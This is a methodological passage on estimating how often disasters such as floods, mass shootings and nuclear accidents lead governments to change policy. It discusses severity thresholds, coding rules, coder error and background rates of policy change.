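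Borrowing a threshold from an existing database, such as EM-DAT, which covers natural and technological disasters internationally, removes some of the temptation. According to EM-DAT's *Entry Criteria*, a disaster qualifies if at least ten people are dead or missing, if at least 100 are injured, displaced or otherwise affected, or if there is an emergency declaration or a call for international help. The last criterion is a problem for estimating r because governments declare emergencies. A small disaster is more likely to qualify if the government is active, and active governments may also be more likely to change the law afterwards. A forecaster can avoid this problem by keeping only the entries that qualify on deaths or people affected.

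Counting only events with casualties would be simpler still, but it would exclude Three Mile Island and conflict with Birkland's definition, which includes events that only reveal a possible harm. Among the Swiss floods, a minimum of ten deaths would leave only those of 1868, 1910 and 2000, assuming that the 1876 flood, for which no death toll exists, killed fewer than ten people. The estimated rate of policy change would be 1 out of 3, and the analyst would have discarded two of the three floods that shifted policy.

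Harmless events are hard to count because there are so many of them. Every industrial plant has valves that stick and alarms that go off. An analyst who wants to include near misses needs a test that does not depend on what happened later, such as whether the operator was legally required to report the event and the public heard about it within days. Without such a test, the analyst will probably include the near misses that led to an inquiry and never hear of the rest.

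### Which events without a response are relevant

As the threshold falls, more events without a response enter the list, and at some point the added events stop being informative. Mahoney and Goertz (2004), in *The Possibility Principle*, proposed including a case without the outcome only if the outcome was possible there. They intended this rule for researchers who explain rare events such as revolutions and wars, since no such event occurs in almost any country in almost any year.

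*Negative Case Selection* (Mikkelsen 2017) explains the rule with the ravens paradox. The claim that all ravens are black is logically equivalent to the claim that anything not black is not a raven. A white shoe therefore supports the claim, but collecting shoes would be a poor way to study ravens. Skocpol, whose book on revolutions Geddes criticised, likewise compared her three revolutions with crises that could have become revolutions. In Prussia, for example, uprisings broke out in 1848, but the army did not dissolve as the French army had.

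For a disaster, "possible" should mean that the government had authority over the hazard and had not already made the change in question. An analyst using this definition might remove the 1876 flood because, according to Glaus and colleagues, the legal changes of the 1870s satisfied the demands for reform. The analyst might also remove the four floods from 2007 to 2014, arguing that the country had only just adopted a new approach. The rate would then be 3 out of 8, or 38%.

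Almost any inaction looks inevitable afterwards, so an analyst who removes every event after which the opposition was too strong will be left with only the events that led to a response. Mahoney and Goertz ask researchers to choose and justify a cutoff on each relevant factor, above which they consider the outcome possible. Lenihan tried this in a study of when governments intervene in foreign takeovers. Setting the cutoffs at each factor's median, and then at its average, removed hardly any cases. In *Appendix F* of the resulting book, Lenihan objects that such cutoffs are subjective and always open to counterargument.

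Lenihan also argues that keeping irrelevant cases does little harm, because they can only make a real relationship look weaker. This is a fair defence in a study of causes, but not in an estimate of a response rate. Adding 13 floods after which no shift was possible would cut the Swiss rate from 23% to 12%.

Mikkelsen describes choosing relevant cases as a back-and-forth between theory and evidence, in which researchers revise the group as they learn more. Someone estimating r can't work this way without letting the outcomes influence the denominator. They should judge whether a policy response was possible using only facts available on the day of the disaster. They should not treat political opposition as making a response impossible, because the forecaster wants r to reflect the chance that opponents will block it.

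### Place, period and changes in reporting

One disaster can give many governments a reason to act. Glaus and colleagues mention that the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima drew very different reactions. Suppose an accident leads to new rules in two of the ten countries that use the technology. The response rate is 100% if any government's action counts, 20% if each country is a separate case, and 0% if all ten must act. Each figure is valid for some purpose, but a forecaster who applies the first to a particular government will greatly overestimate the chance that it will act.

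The first year of the list should not be the year of a famous disaster. Glaus and colleagues started in the mid-nineteenth century because systematic river measurements began then, a reason unrelated to policy. The last year also matters, because laws take time to pass. If the Swiss list had ended in 1989, it would have contained five floods and one paradigm shift, a rate of 20%. The law that followed the 1987 flood passed in 1991, which raised the rate for the same five floods to 40%. Recent events should stay off the list until they have had as long to produce a response as the older ones.

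Records also improve over time. The number of disasters in EM-DAT rises steeply from the 1960s, and EM-DAT's *Specific Biases* attributes most of this to better reporting. An American government office began compiling disaster data in 1973, and satellites, personal computers and the web later made distant events easier to find. EM-DAT strongly recommends excluding pre-2000 data from trend analyses. Coverage also varies by place and hazard. It is worse in sub-Saharan Africa, and seven countries, mostly rich ones, account for about a third of the 275 heatwaves recorded from 2000 to 2024.

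Small disasters are the likeliest to be missing, and this can bias r even if nobody pays any attention to policy when compiling the list. Imagine two periods, each with ten large disasters and 40 small ones. Four of the large ones and four of the small ones change policy each time, so the true rate is 8 out of 50, or 16%, in both periods. The early records include every large disaster but only a quarter of the small ones, one of which changed policy. The early rate therefore appears to be 5 out of 20, or 25%. An analyst would conclude that governments had become less responsive, although only the records had changed. (Estimating how many events are missing is a separate task.)

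Ten of the 13 Swiss floods date from 1978 or later. Glaus and colleagues cite a historian who attributes the rise in flood damage since 1977 to more frequent extreme events and to more buildings and more valuable property near rivers. Better records may also have contributed, since the national damage database behind the recent figures starts only in 1972. The hydrological test offers some protection against uneven reporting, because a river's height doesn't depend on press coverage.

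### Linked events and whole fields

Five of the 13 Swiss flood years had two separate floods each, so counting floods instead of years would give 18 events and a rate of 17%. Databases can also count one event several times when it crosses borders. EM-DAT's *General Issues* describes a heatwave that is recorded once for each country, with each country counting deaths in its own way.

Separate events can also share one chance to change policy, if a policy window opens only after experience accumulates. DeLeo and colleagues add that the experience of nearby jurisdictions may contribute. The Swiss floods of 1993, 1999 and 2000 may have jointly influenced the 2001 guideline in this way. Counting them as one episode gives 11 events and a rate of 27%. A workable rule is to merge events of the same kind in the same jurisdiction if the second occurs while legislators are still dealing with the first.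 The analyst has to decide in advance how long that period lasts, for the same reason as with the severity threshold.

The choice of unit matters even more when a list covers several fields. Suppose one industry has a single disaster and the government reforms it, while another has nine disasters and the government never does. Even if the list is complete and every entry is correct, the response rate is 10% per event (1 out of 10) but 50% per field (1 out of 2).

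The gap arises because effective reform prevents later disasters. A field that reforms early contributes one event to the list, while a field that does not reform keeps adding more. If a share f of fields reform after their first disaster and have no others, and each remaining field has m disasters, then

per-event rate = f / (f + (1 − f)m)

This is the selection formula from the previous section with s equal to 1/m. In the example, f is one half and m is nine, so s is one ninth and the per-event rate is 10%. Forgotten failures make r too high, whereas repeated failures in the same few fields lower it, and a list can have both problems.

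The per-event rate can be accurate even though fields leave the list once they reform. If every disaster in every field had the same 20% chance of leading to reform, a long list would show a rate of about 20% per event. The per-field rate would climb towards 100% the longer the analyst watched, because the unreformed fields would have more disasters, so it means little without a stated period. The two rates support conflicting conclusions about governments when some fields reform more readily than others, which is probably the case.

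A forecaster predicting what will follow the first major disaster in a new field should use the reform rate for first disasters. In the two-industry example, one of the two first disasters led to reform, so the rate is 50%. After several disasters without reform, the forecaster should lower the estimate, because the field is more likely to be one where disasters rarely lead to reform. But if past disasters make each new one harder to ignore, that would raise the estimate. Calculating separate rates for first, second and third disasters would show which effect is stronger, although few data sets are large enough.

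Some fields never appear on the list because governments regulated them before anything went badly wrong. Suppose governments regulate four of ten dangerous technologies in time to prevent any disaster. Each of the other six has one disaster, and two of those disasters lead to reform. The response rate is 2 out of 6, or 33%, yet governments acted on six of the ten technologies. The 33% is correct for what happens after a disaster, but it comes only from technologies that governments had failed to make safe beforehand, so a forecaster cannot use it to estimate how often governments control dangerous technologies overall.

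## How to decide whether a government responded

After listing the events, an analyst has to decide which ones a government responded to. Glaus and colleagues counted only changes in the goals of Swiss flood policy, and found three after 13 floods. Counting every new ordinance would almost certainly have given a higher rate. Policy scholars call the difficulty of defining policy change the dependent variable problem. *Re-Visiting the New Orthodoxy of Policy Dynamics* (Howlett and Cashore, 2007) quotes a researcher who thought the debate about the causes of welfare cuts could not get beyond hypotheses until scholars agreed on what they were measuring.

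### Choosing what to count

A disaster can lead to news coverage, a hearing, a bill, a law, an agency rule, a treaty or a safety body that an industry sets up for itself. Items later in this list are not always stronger. An agency can often write a binding rule without a new law, and a treaty may only oblige states to tell each other about accidents.

A coding rule, which assigns each event to "response" or "no response", should be based on what governments decide. The effects of those decisions belong in e, the fraction by which a response reduces the danger. An analyst who counts only laws that worked, and then multiplies by e, discounts for ineffective laws twice. Effects are also a poor measure of what governments decided. Many comparative studies of environmental policy use pollution levels to measure policy change because the data are easy to get, but emissions also fall in a recession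 or when power stations change fuel. In *Measuring environmental policy change*, Knill, Schulze and Tosun (2011) compared clean air policies with emissions in 24 advanced democracies from 1976 to 2003 and found no consistent link.

Policy can also change in either direction, so Knill and colleagues record expansion and dismantling separately for three things: whether a policy exists, which instruments it uses, and how strict those instruments are and whom they cover. A government can add a new tax on a pollutant and relax the emission limit in the same year. If r is used to estimate remaining risk, a coder who ignores direction will count a law that weakens safety as if it reduced the danger.

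The rule also has to specify a government and a deadline. A short deadline misses slow reforms, including those delayed only because the legislature meets every other year, as some American state legislatures do. A longer deadline catches more of these reforms but also counts more changes that would have happened without the disaster.

### How large a change has to be

Analysts who want to count only major changes need a scale. The most widely used one comes from *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State* (Hall 1993), a study of British economic policy between 1970 and 1989. It separates the goals of a policy, the instruments that serve them and the settings of those instruments. If the goal is to relieve poverty among the elderly, the instrument might be a state pension and its setting the amount paid. In the table, the British examples are Hall's and the pollution examples come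 from Howlett and Cashore.

| Order of change | What changes | British economic policy | Pollution control |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Settings only | A new minimum lending rate | A stricter emission limit |
| Second | Instruments and their settings | Cash limits on public spending (1976) | An emissions tax in place of a limit |
| Third | Goals, instruments and settings | The move from Keynesian to monetarist policy | Designing cleaner production instead of treating waste at the end of the pipe |

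An analyst who requires a higher order of change will find a lower response rate. Hall says that third-order changes are relatively rare and that smaller changes do not automatically lead to them. But Howlett and Cashore cite studies of farm policy in the European Union, Canada and Australia in which small adjustments added up to a new approach over two decades. A coder who looked for third-order change within two years of each event would have recorded none.

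The scale is also hard to apply. Wilder and Howlett (2013), in *The Politics of Policy Anomalies*, report that two later studies of Hall's own British case used the same materials and reached considerably different conclusions. One found changes much more significant than second-order change but too small to call a paradigm shift. Howlett and Cashore would replace Hall's three elements with six by dividing both the ends and the means of policy into three levels of abstraction. This describes a reform more precisely but gives coders more boundaries to disagree about.

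There may be no natural boundary between major and minor policy change. In *Ideas and Policy Change*, Baumgartner (2013) examined the distribution of budget changes by size at three levels of aggregation. The results were similar at each level, which he took to suggest that a single process may produce changes of every order. If so, the coder chooses where to draw the line, much as with the damage threshold for floods, and the analyst should report the rate for more than one cutoff.

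Another approach is to sort responses by kind. *Policy Shock*, the 2017 book of case studies that Balleisen and colleagues edited, describes a range that runs from cosmetic measures that mask inaction to new incentives, transparency requirements, reorganised institutions and tighter standards. One of its editors, Jonathan Wiener, listed eight types in a 2014 presentation of the project:

- changes of personnel
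- more monitoring, assessment or disclosure
- delegation to private actors such as insurers
- stricter standards
- heavier penalties or liability
- reorganised institutions
- money for research on new technology
- economic incentives

This list helps a coder notice responses that involve no new law. It does not rank them, and almost any item on it can be cosmetic. For example, a government can rename an agency, or dismiss an official and change nothing else. One workable test is to treat a response as symbolic unless it requires someone outside the government to do something they did not have to do before. This test would classify some useful measures, such as research funding, as symbolic, so a coder who uses it should disclose that.

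### Mass shootings and state gun laws

*The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) shows the effect of the definition of a response most clearly, because it measured several kinds of response to the same events. It listed 169 mass shootings in the United States from 1989 to 2014. Each shooting killed at least four people besides the attacker, including at least three who were not the attacker's relatives or partners. None of the shootings was connected with gangs, drugs or other crime. Such shootings accounted for about 0.13% of gun deaths in the period.

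To measure policy, they searched a legal database for firearm bills in all 50 state legislatures and found 20,409 from 1990 to 2014, of which 3,199 became law. They left out resolutions, executive orders and ballot initiatives.

Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in a state that had a shooting with the change in other states over the same period. Suppose gun bills rise by 30% in a state after a shooting and by 13% elsewhere. The method attributes to the shooting only the growth beyond the general trend, 1.30 / 1.13, or about 15%. In simplified form, their model is

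expected number of bills = exp(state effect + year effect + β × shooting in the previous year + controls)

The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, such as California and Wyoming, and the year effect accounts for changes common to all states. The controls include the party in power, unemployment and whether the legislature met that year. The percentage effect of a shooting is exp(β) − 1. For bills, β is 0.143, so the estimated increase is 15%, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 32%.

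The method works only if shootings do not tend to happen where gun policy was about to change anyway. Luca and colleagues tested 32 economic, demographic and policy variables and found that only unemployment predicted shootings. They also randomly assigned imaginary shootings to years without a real one, 1,000 times. The test statistic for the real shootings was larger than those from at least 99% of these trials.

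| Definition of a response | Estimated effect of a mass shooting |
|---|---|
| National television news about guns | Up roughly 300% at first, and still raised a week later |
| Gun bills introduced | Up 15% |
| Gun laws of any kind | Up 9%, not statistically significant |
| Laws that loosen gun control, under Republican legislatures | Up 115% |
| Laws that tighten gun control | Down 5%, not statistically significant |
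| Laws that tighten gun control, after ten or more deaths | Up, statistically significant, but based on only 11 cases of a state in a given year |

An analyst who measures attention or counts bills will conclude that shootings provoke a response, while one who counts stricter laws will find no clear evidence of it. The confidence interval for stricter laws runs from a fall of about 22% to a rise of about 16%, which rules out a large average increase but not a modest one.

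The size of the loosening effect is also uncertain. Luca and colleagues report a 115% increase in their text, but the coefficients in their table imply 123% to 135%, and the confidence interval is very wide. The average state passed a loosening law only about once every four years, so even doubling that rate adds less than one law per shooting. The direction of the effect is clear, though. Luca and colleagues explain that supporters of gun rights were better organised than their opponents during these years and more likely to write letters or donate money, so they were better able to use a surge of attention.

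A state can both tighten and loosen its gun laws in response to the same shooting. After the 2018 shooting at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School, Florida raised the minimum age for buying a rifle, and the following year it allowed more teachers to carry guns in schools. A coder who has to enter one "yes" or "no" for Florida needs a rule for such cases, such as recording the two laws separately.

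None of these percentages is a response rate. A 15% increase in bills does not mean that 15% of shootings led to a bill. Coding the same data as yes or no would give very different numbers, because state legislators introduce gun bills all the time. Counting each state in each year as one case, at least 90% of cases had a gun bill and at least half had a new gun law, with or without a shooting. Treating any gun bill within a year as a response would therefore give a rate above 90%, which would be almost useless for measuring the influence of shootings.

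The choice of government matters here too. The year effect absorbs anything that changes in every state at once, so the method cannot detect a national response such as a federal law. Luca and colleagues did look for effects in neighbouring states, and found no significant ones for the number of bills or laws. Voters' reactions can also differ from the government's. Yousaf (2021), in *Sticking to One's Guns*, found that mass shootings reduced the Republican vote share by 1.7 percentage points in the counties where they happened. But Republicans were loosening gun laws in the states they controlled, so a forecaster who took the election result as a sign of coming policy would have had the direction wrong in those states.

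### Three nuclear accidents

The same nuclear accident can count as changing policy or not, depending on how policy change is defined. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates American reactors, says in its *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* that Three Mile Island had "the greatest impact on nuclear regulation of any single event in history". But *Disaster Politics and Agenda Setting*, a student paper by Mowl (2005), summarises a 1998 article by Birkland as finding that the accident "had no real effect on policy", although it became a rallying cry for opponents of nuclear power. Both claims could be right if the first is about safety rules and the second is about the larger decision of whether to build reactors.

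The changes to safety rules are well documented. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* lists new requirements for plant equipment, revised operator training and staffing, regular emergency drills and a separate enforcement office within the agency. The industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979 to inspect its own plants. On Hall's scale these are mostly first- and second-order changes. For example, the NRC had begun stationing inspectors at plants under a programme authorised in 1977, and after the accident it expanded this to at least two inspectors per plant. The goal of policy, to let companies run reactors under licence if they do so safely, stayed the same.

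Chernobyl looks like the reverse case. Less than four weeks after the accident, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) decided to hold a review meeting, which took place from 25 to 29 August 1986, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). In September, states adopted two conventions, one on early notification and one on assistance. In the United States, however, the NRC concluded that it did not need to change its regulations immediately and was already considering most of the issues worth further study.

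After Fukushima, the IAEA's members agreed only on a non-binding action plan, but in March 2012 the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for natural disasters worse than those they were built to withstand.

| Definition of a response | Three Mile Island (1979) | Chernobyl (1986) | Fukushima (2011) | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US regulator tightens its requirements within two years | Yes | No | Yes | 2 of 3 |
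| The industry sets up a new safety body within one year | Yes | No | No | 1 of 3 |
| The industry sets up a new safety body within five years | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| States adopt a binding treaty within two years | No | Yes | No | 1 of 3 |

Three famous accidents cannot provide a usable rate, but they show how much the count depends on the rule for coding a response. Three Mile Island counts if operator training, regulatory reform or a new industry body is enough, but not if the definition requires a treaty. A longer deadline alone raises the number of accidents followed by a new industry body from one to all three, because nuclear operators founded their world association in 1989, three years after Chernobyl, and Japanese companies reorganised an older institute into a new safety body in 2012, the year after Fukushima. The coder must also decide whether that reorganised institute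 counts as new.

Two definitions can also give the same rate for different events. The one-year industry rule and the treaty rule both give one in three, but the first counts Three Mile Island and the second counts Chernobyl. The rules differ in the kind of response they count, not only in how strict they are. The two conventions oblige states to report accidents and help them to assist each other, whereas the American reforms changed how companies ran reactors. A forecaster therefore has good reason to use the treaty row for questions about international control of AI and another row for questions about safer practice at companies.

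The evidence for a "no" deserves as much scrutiny as the evidence for a "yes". The NRC published its factual account of Chernobyl in January 1987, its assessment of what the accident meant for American rules in April 1989 and its follow-up studies in June 1992. A coder who allowed two years for a response would have entered "no" a year before the agency reached a decision. It is also debatable whether deciding, after a review, to leave the rules alone is the same as ignoring the accident.

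Agencies' own histories are convenient sources, but they tend to make it look as though the government responded. An agency has an interest in appearing to have learned from an accident, and the improvements it lists may have followed the accident without being caused by it. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Improved Plant Safety Performance* names Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima as reminders to keep improving, then lists changes made over more than 45 years. A coder who relied on it alone might record a response to each accident.

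### When coders disagree

People apply even a written definition differently, and Luca and colleagues are unusual in having measured how often. They hired eight coders to read summaries of the 3,199 gun laws and label each law as tightening gun control, loosening it, doing both, doing neither, or too unclear to judge. Two coders labelled each law separately. The coders did not know the purpose of the study, and the summaries did not give the state, the year or the party in power. Every batch of 50 summaries included five that the researchers had already labelled, and coders could earn a bonus of up to 50% for matching those labels.

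The two coders agreed on 52% of laws. Luca and colleagues compare this with the 20% agreement expected by chance, which assumes that all five labels are equally common. But more than half of the laws on which the coders agreed were tightening laws. Coders who guessed labels in the same proportions as in the agreed laws would have agreed about a third of the time, so the 20% baseline is too low.

Luca and colleagues measured direction using only the laws that both coders marked as tightening (872) or both marked as loosening (312), which made up 37% of the total. The coders disagreed on another 48%, and both called the rest neutral, mixed or unclear.

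Some of the mistakes may have come from misleading words in the summaries. One law raised the penalty for carrying a concealed gun and deleted a penalty that had become redundant. It tightened gun control, but coders who noticed only the word "deletes" may have thought it also loosened it. Another law barred cities from suing gun makers, which loosened control, though the word "bars" suggests the opposite. The coders were judging short summaries of single laws. Deciding whether a disaster led to a meaningful reform requires reading many documents and judging what caused what, so agreement could well be lower.

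Dropping the disputed laws could have biased the results if, for example, laws passed after shootings were harder to classify. But Luca and colleagues found that coders disagreed about as often on laws passed after a shooting as on other laws. They also compared 100 disputed laws with 100 undisputed ones and found a similar number of minor measures in each group, so they concluded that inattention was the more likely cause of disagreement. Dropping the laws still makes the estimates less precise, which is one reason the result on tightening is hard to interpret.

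### How coding errors change the response rate

The effect of such mistakes depends on two quantities. Sensitivity is the share of real responses that the coder marks as responses. Specificity is the share of events without a response that the coder correctly marks as having none. If r is the true response rate, then

coded rate = r × sensitivity + (1 − r) × (1 − specificity)

The first term is the real responses that the coder catches, and the second is the false positives, events the coder wrongly marks as having a response.

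If governments responded to 10 of 100 disasters, a coder with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity would find nine of the ten responses. The coder would also wrongly record a response for 20% of the other 90 disasters, which is 18. The coded response rate would be 27%, and two thirds of the recorded responses would be false.

False positives outnumber missed responses because only ten of the events led to a response and 90 did not. Perfect sensitivity would raise the coded rate slightly, to 28%. Raising specificity to 95% instead would cut it to 13.5%. Specificity would have to be about 99% for the two kinds of error to cancel at this true rate.

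| True response rate | Coded rate with 80% specificity | Coded rate with 95% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23.5% | 9.3% |
| 10% | 27% | 13.5% |
| 20% | 34% | 22% |
| 40% | 48% | 39% |
| 70% | 69% | 64.5% |

Sensitivity is 90% throughout the table. With 80% specificity, the coded rate would be 20% even if governments never responded. When the true rate is above two thirds, the coded rate is too low rather than too high, because missed responses outnumber false positives.

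In the gun-law data, requiring both coders to agree produced fewer false positives than accepting either coder's judgment, but missed more real cases. Among laws that the researchers had labelled as tightening, both coders chose "tightening" 67% of the time, and at least one did so 91% of the time. Among laws labelled as loosening, both coders wrongly chose "tightening" in 2% of cases, and at least one did in 15%. If 10% of a set of laws were tightening and 90% loosening, requiring agreement would put the share of tightening laws at about 9%, while accepting either coder's judgment would put it at 22%. The stricter rule comes much closer to the true 10%, even though it misses a third of the tightening laws. This comparison excludes neutral laws, which the coders found hardest, so false positives could be more common in ordinary use.

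Broad definitions also tend to lower specificity. Suppose a coder counts any of the eight types of response that Wiener lists, and has a 3% chance of wrongly seeing each type. If these mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false positive per event is 1 − 0.97⁸, or about 22%. Specificity therefore falls from 97% for a single type to about 78% for all eight.

The formula assumes that the coder makes errors at the same rate for every event. But a famous disaster has more histories, hearings and claims of influence, so a coder who searches until something turns up will find more evidence of a response. Using the same sources and search time for every event reduces this problem. So does hiding the disaster from the people who judge whether a law was major or minor, as Luca and colleagues hid the dates and places. However, whoever decides whether the disaster caused the law has to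 know about both.

Estimating sensitivity or specificity also requires a set of correct answers to compare against. Luca and colleagues used their own labels, which were careful but still the judgement of three people. If two experts disagree because one requires a new law and the other accepts an inspection manual, neither has made an error, and the analyst should report two rates. The formula applies once the analyst has fixed a definition and checked a sample of events closely enough to know how often ordinary coding gets them wrong. The analyst can also use those error rates to correct the coded rate.

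## Separating the effect of an event from change that was already coming

Governments change policy all the time, so some laws that follow a disaster would have passed without it. For instance, the Swiss policy shift that Glaus and colleagues credit to the 2005 flood was already under way. An analyst can therefore list every event and code every response correctly but still overestimate how much disasters change policy.

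### The background rate

The background rate, q, is how often policy changes in the same way over the same period without a focusing event. Suppose 40 of 100 governments pass a major safety law within five years of a disaster, while 25 of 100 similar governments pass one in five years without a disaster. Then r is 40%, q is 25%, and the disasters account for 15 of the 40 laws.

Of the 100 governments that had a disaster, 75 would otherwise have done nothing, and the disaster changed the outcome for 15 of those, or 20%. To derive this in general, let p be the chance that a disaster is enough to change policy by itself. Policy stays the same only if neither the disaster nor ordinary politics changes it. If the two causes act independently, then

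1 − r = (1 − q)(1 − p)

Solving for p gives the share attributable to events:

p = (r − q) / (1 − q)

Independence means that a disaster is as likely to be enough to produce a law where reform was already coming as where it was not. Kingdon's theory gives a reason to doubt this. In his theory, a disaster leads to reform only if a proposal is ready and legislators are willing, and those conditions also make reform more likely without a disaster. In the extreme case, a disaster would be enough only for the 25 governments that were about to act anyway. Then r would equal q and the formula would give zero, even though a quarter of the disasters were enough to produce a law.

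The simple difference, r − q, gives the net number of extra reforms if the governments without a disaster are a fair comparison. It does not require the independence assumption, which forecasters need mainly when they apply p to a field with a different background rate.

The background rate also depends on the deadline. In the table, ordinary politics has a 5% chance of producing the reform each year, and a disaster adds a one-time 20% chance soon afterward.

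| Deadline | Background rate (q) | Response rate (r) | Difference (r − q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 10% | 28% | 18 points |
| 5 years | 23% | 38% | 15 points |
| 10 years | 40% | 52% | 12 points |
| 20 years | 64% | 71% | 7 points |

The response rate more than doubles between the first row and the last, although the disaster is equally powerful in both.

Ignoring q also exaggerates how much risk a disaster removes. With the figures used earlier (an initial risk of 10%, a response that halves it and r at 40%), the risk after the disaster is 8%. But with q at 25%, ordinary politics would have brought the risk down to 8.75% anyway, so the disaster removes 0.75 percentage points, not 2.

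Researchers need places or periods without the event to measure q, so Luca and colleagues compared states that had mass shootings with states that did not. Most case studies have no such comparison.

### Disasters and policy in 85 countries

In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction* (2021), Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues tested whether countries with worse disasters went on to improve their policies more. Under the Hyogo Framework for Action, a 2005 international agreement, governments scored their own progress on 22 goals for reducing disaster risk. They used a scale from 1 (minor achievement) to 5 (comprehensive achievement) in four rounds of reports between 2007 and 2015. Nohrstedt and colleagues measured policy change as the difference between a country's average score in 2007–2011 and its average in 2011–2015.

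They compared these changes with EM-DAT's records of disasters in 2007–2011, using the number of events, deaths, people affected and economic losses. They divided each figure by the country's long-run average, because a flood that is exceptional in one country may be routine in another. They calculated that average over 10, 20, 30 and 40 years to check whether the result depended on the choice of baseline.

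About 74% of the 85 countries improved. All 85 had at least one recorded disaster, so a before-and-after comparison would give a response rate of 74%. But countries that had more or worse disasters than usual generally improved no more than the others, and on most measures slightly less. This held for all four baselines, regardless of income, starting scores or type of hazard.

Much of the improvement therefore probably had other causes. One possible cause is the framework itself, under which every government had the same goals and was asked to report regularly. But the study can't be used to estimate q, because Nohrstedt and colleagues left out the nine countries that had no recorded disasters. They compared heavier exposure with lighter exposure, so they would have missed the effect on policy if even a mild disaster was enough to produce all of it.

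A case study of a single country could mislead. Chile's economic losses were more than five times its 30-year average, and its score then rose by 0.85 points, the second-largest gain, so a historian could easily connect the gain to the losses. But the largest gain, 1.55 points, was in Swaziland, where disasters had affected fewer people than usual. Japan reported no change, despite the 2011 tsunami and the Fukushima accident.

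The scores are a weak point because officials, mostly from disaster agencies, graded their own countries. No funding depended on the result, so they had little to gain from exaggerating. But a disaster may expose weaknesses and lead officials to grade more harshly, which would hide real improvements. Nohrstedt and colleagues checked the scores against published research for only two countries, Swaziland and Chile.

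The timing could also hide an effect. The disasters and the "before" scores cover the same years, so a government that reacted to a 2007 disaster by 2009 raised its starting score and appeared to change less afterwards. Reforms made after 2015 do not appear in the data.

A specific reform also has little effect on a national average, since raising one of the 22 goals from 2 to 5 adds only about 0.14 points. Japan replaced its nuclear regulator in 2012, which many coders would count as a major response to Fukushima, yet its average did not change. The finding therefore applies to general preparedness and does not rule out that disasters often lead to narrower laws.

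Research on climate policy supports the same conclusion. In *Don't expect extreme weather to spur climate policy change*, Grossmann describes work by the political scientist Sam Rowan, who found that temperature shocks and natural disasters do not seem to produce climate reforms at any level of government. Climate policy was slowly advancing anyway, so an analyst who looked only at places that had disasters would still have found plenty of new policies.

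### Speeding up, redirecting or blocking a reform

A yes-or-no count also misses a disaster's effect on the timing of a reform. Suppose a law that would have passed in year eight passes in year two because of an accident. An analyst using a five-year deadline would give the accident full credit for the law, but one using a ten-year deadline would give it none. The accident actually added six years of protection. If the hazard has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and the law halves that chance, the six extra years reduce the total risk by about three percentage points. To measure this effect, an analyst has to compare the dates of reforms in places with and without a disaster.

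A disaster can also shift effort away from other hazards. *Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide* (Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues, 2022) compared 673 disasters with 3,604 measures that cities reported taking to adapt to climate change. Of these measures, 47% targeted a kind of disaster that had recently struck the city's region. However, larger cities and cities in politically stable countries took more measures regardless of disasters. After the researchers allowed for these and other differences, cities with more disasters did not take more measures against the same hazard, and they took fewer against other hazards. A city may therefore respond to a flood partly by doing less about heatwaves, which a coder who looks only for flood defences will miss.

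In other cases a disaster may block reform. *Focusing attention, defocusing policy* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2026) models mathematically how this could happen even as public concern rises. In the model, a government seeking re-election divides the country's output between consumption, rebuilding and climate mitigation, which makes future disasters less likely. After a disaster, voters expect more disasters and overestimate any real increase in the underlying hazard, so they want more mitigation. But the disaster also destroys output and creates a need for rebuilding, which makes mitigation harder to afford. Spending on mitigation falls if this effect outweighs the extra demand.

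Voters in the model value mitigation partly as insurance. Once they think a disaster is very likely, a small reduction in its probability reassures them less, so more fear does not always increase their demand for mitigation.

The two effects can also last for different lengths of time. In a simplified version of the model, the change in mitigation t years after a disaster is

a × hᵗ − b × kᵗ

where a is the initial push from public concern, b is the initial squeeze on resources, and h and k are the shares of each that remain from one year to the next. As an illustration, let a be 3, b be 2, h be 0.5 and k be 0.9. Mitigation is then 1 unit above normal at first, 0.3 below normal after one year and 1.1 below after five. A researcher who looked straight after the disaster would record a response, and one who looked five years later would record a setback.

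Galanis and colleagues built the rise in concern into their model, so it shows only that concern can rise while policy falls, not that concern does rise or that policy usually falls. Their separate measurements are much more limited. In early 1990, eight major storms struck Western Europe within 35 days. Finland, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and Denmark had far more climate-related disasters that year than their historical averages. From 1990 to 2000, these four countries had on average 0.3 fewer mitigation laws each than 12 other Western European countries.

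Galanis and colleagues call this an illustration and not a test, with good reason. With only four countries, a difference of 0.3 laws per country amounts to about one law in total. Neither group had passed any mitigation laws in the 1980s, so the earlier trends are little evidence of whether the groups would have stayed alike. The count also depends on what the database includes. It has no mitigation laws for the four countries before 1997, although Finland has taxed carbon since 1990 and Denmark since 1992.

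### Fifteen extreme weather events in the United States

Leanne Giordono, Hilary Boudet and Alexander Gard-Murray avoided selecting on the outcome by choosing events that could have changed local policy, whether or not they did. Their 2020 study covers 15 extreme weather events between March 2012 and June 2017, including floods, tornadoes, wildfires, extreme heat and a landslide. Rosbach describes the results in *Natural disasters must be unusual or deadly to prompt local climate policy change*, an article from Giordono's university.

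The researchers used qualitative comparative analysis, a method for finding combinations of conditions that regularly occur with an outcome. They found two combinations that led communities to adopt policies for future disasters. Both required a high-impact event, meaning one with many deaths or a presidential disaster declaration. In the first, the community leaned Democratic and the media covered the event intensively. In the second, the community leaned Republican and had recently experienced other uncommon weather.

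This is consistent with the finding that severity made little difference across 85 countries. A severe event may be necessary for local change but not sufficient, in which case many severe events will still change nothing. Some of the 15 communities made no policy changes. The others mostly took modest steps, such as building levees, fire breaks or tornado shelters, and the researchers found no new policies to cut emissions.

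The two combinations are better treated as hypotheses than as rules. Four yes-or-no conditions (impact, party, media coverage and earlier events) can combine in 16 ways, more than the number of events, so some patterns could easily arise by chance. Presidential declarations are also a problem because, like the emergency declarations in EM-DAT's criteria, they depend partly on how active officials are. Most importantly for estimating p, the researchers did not study communities without an extreme event. Some of those communities may have built levees and shelters too, so q is unknown.

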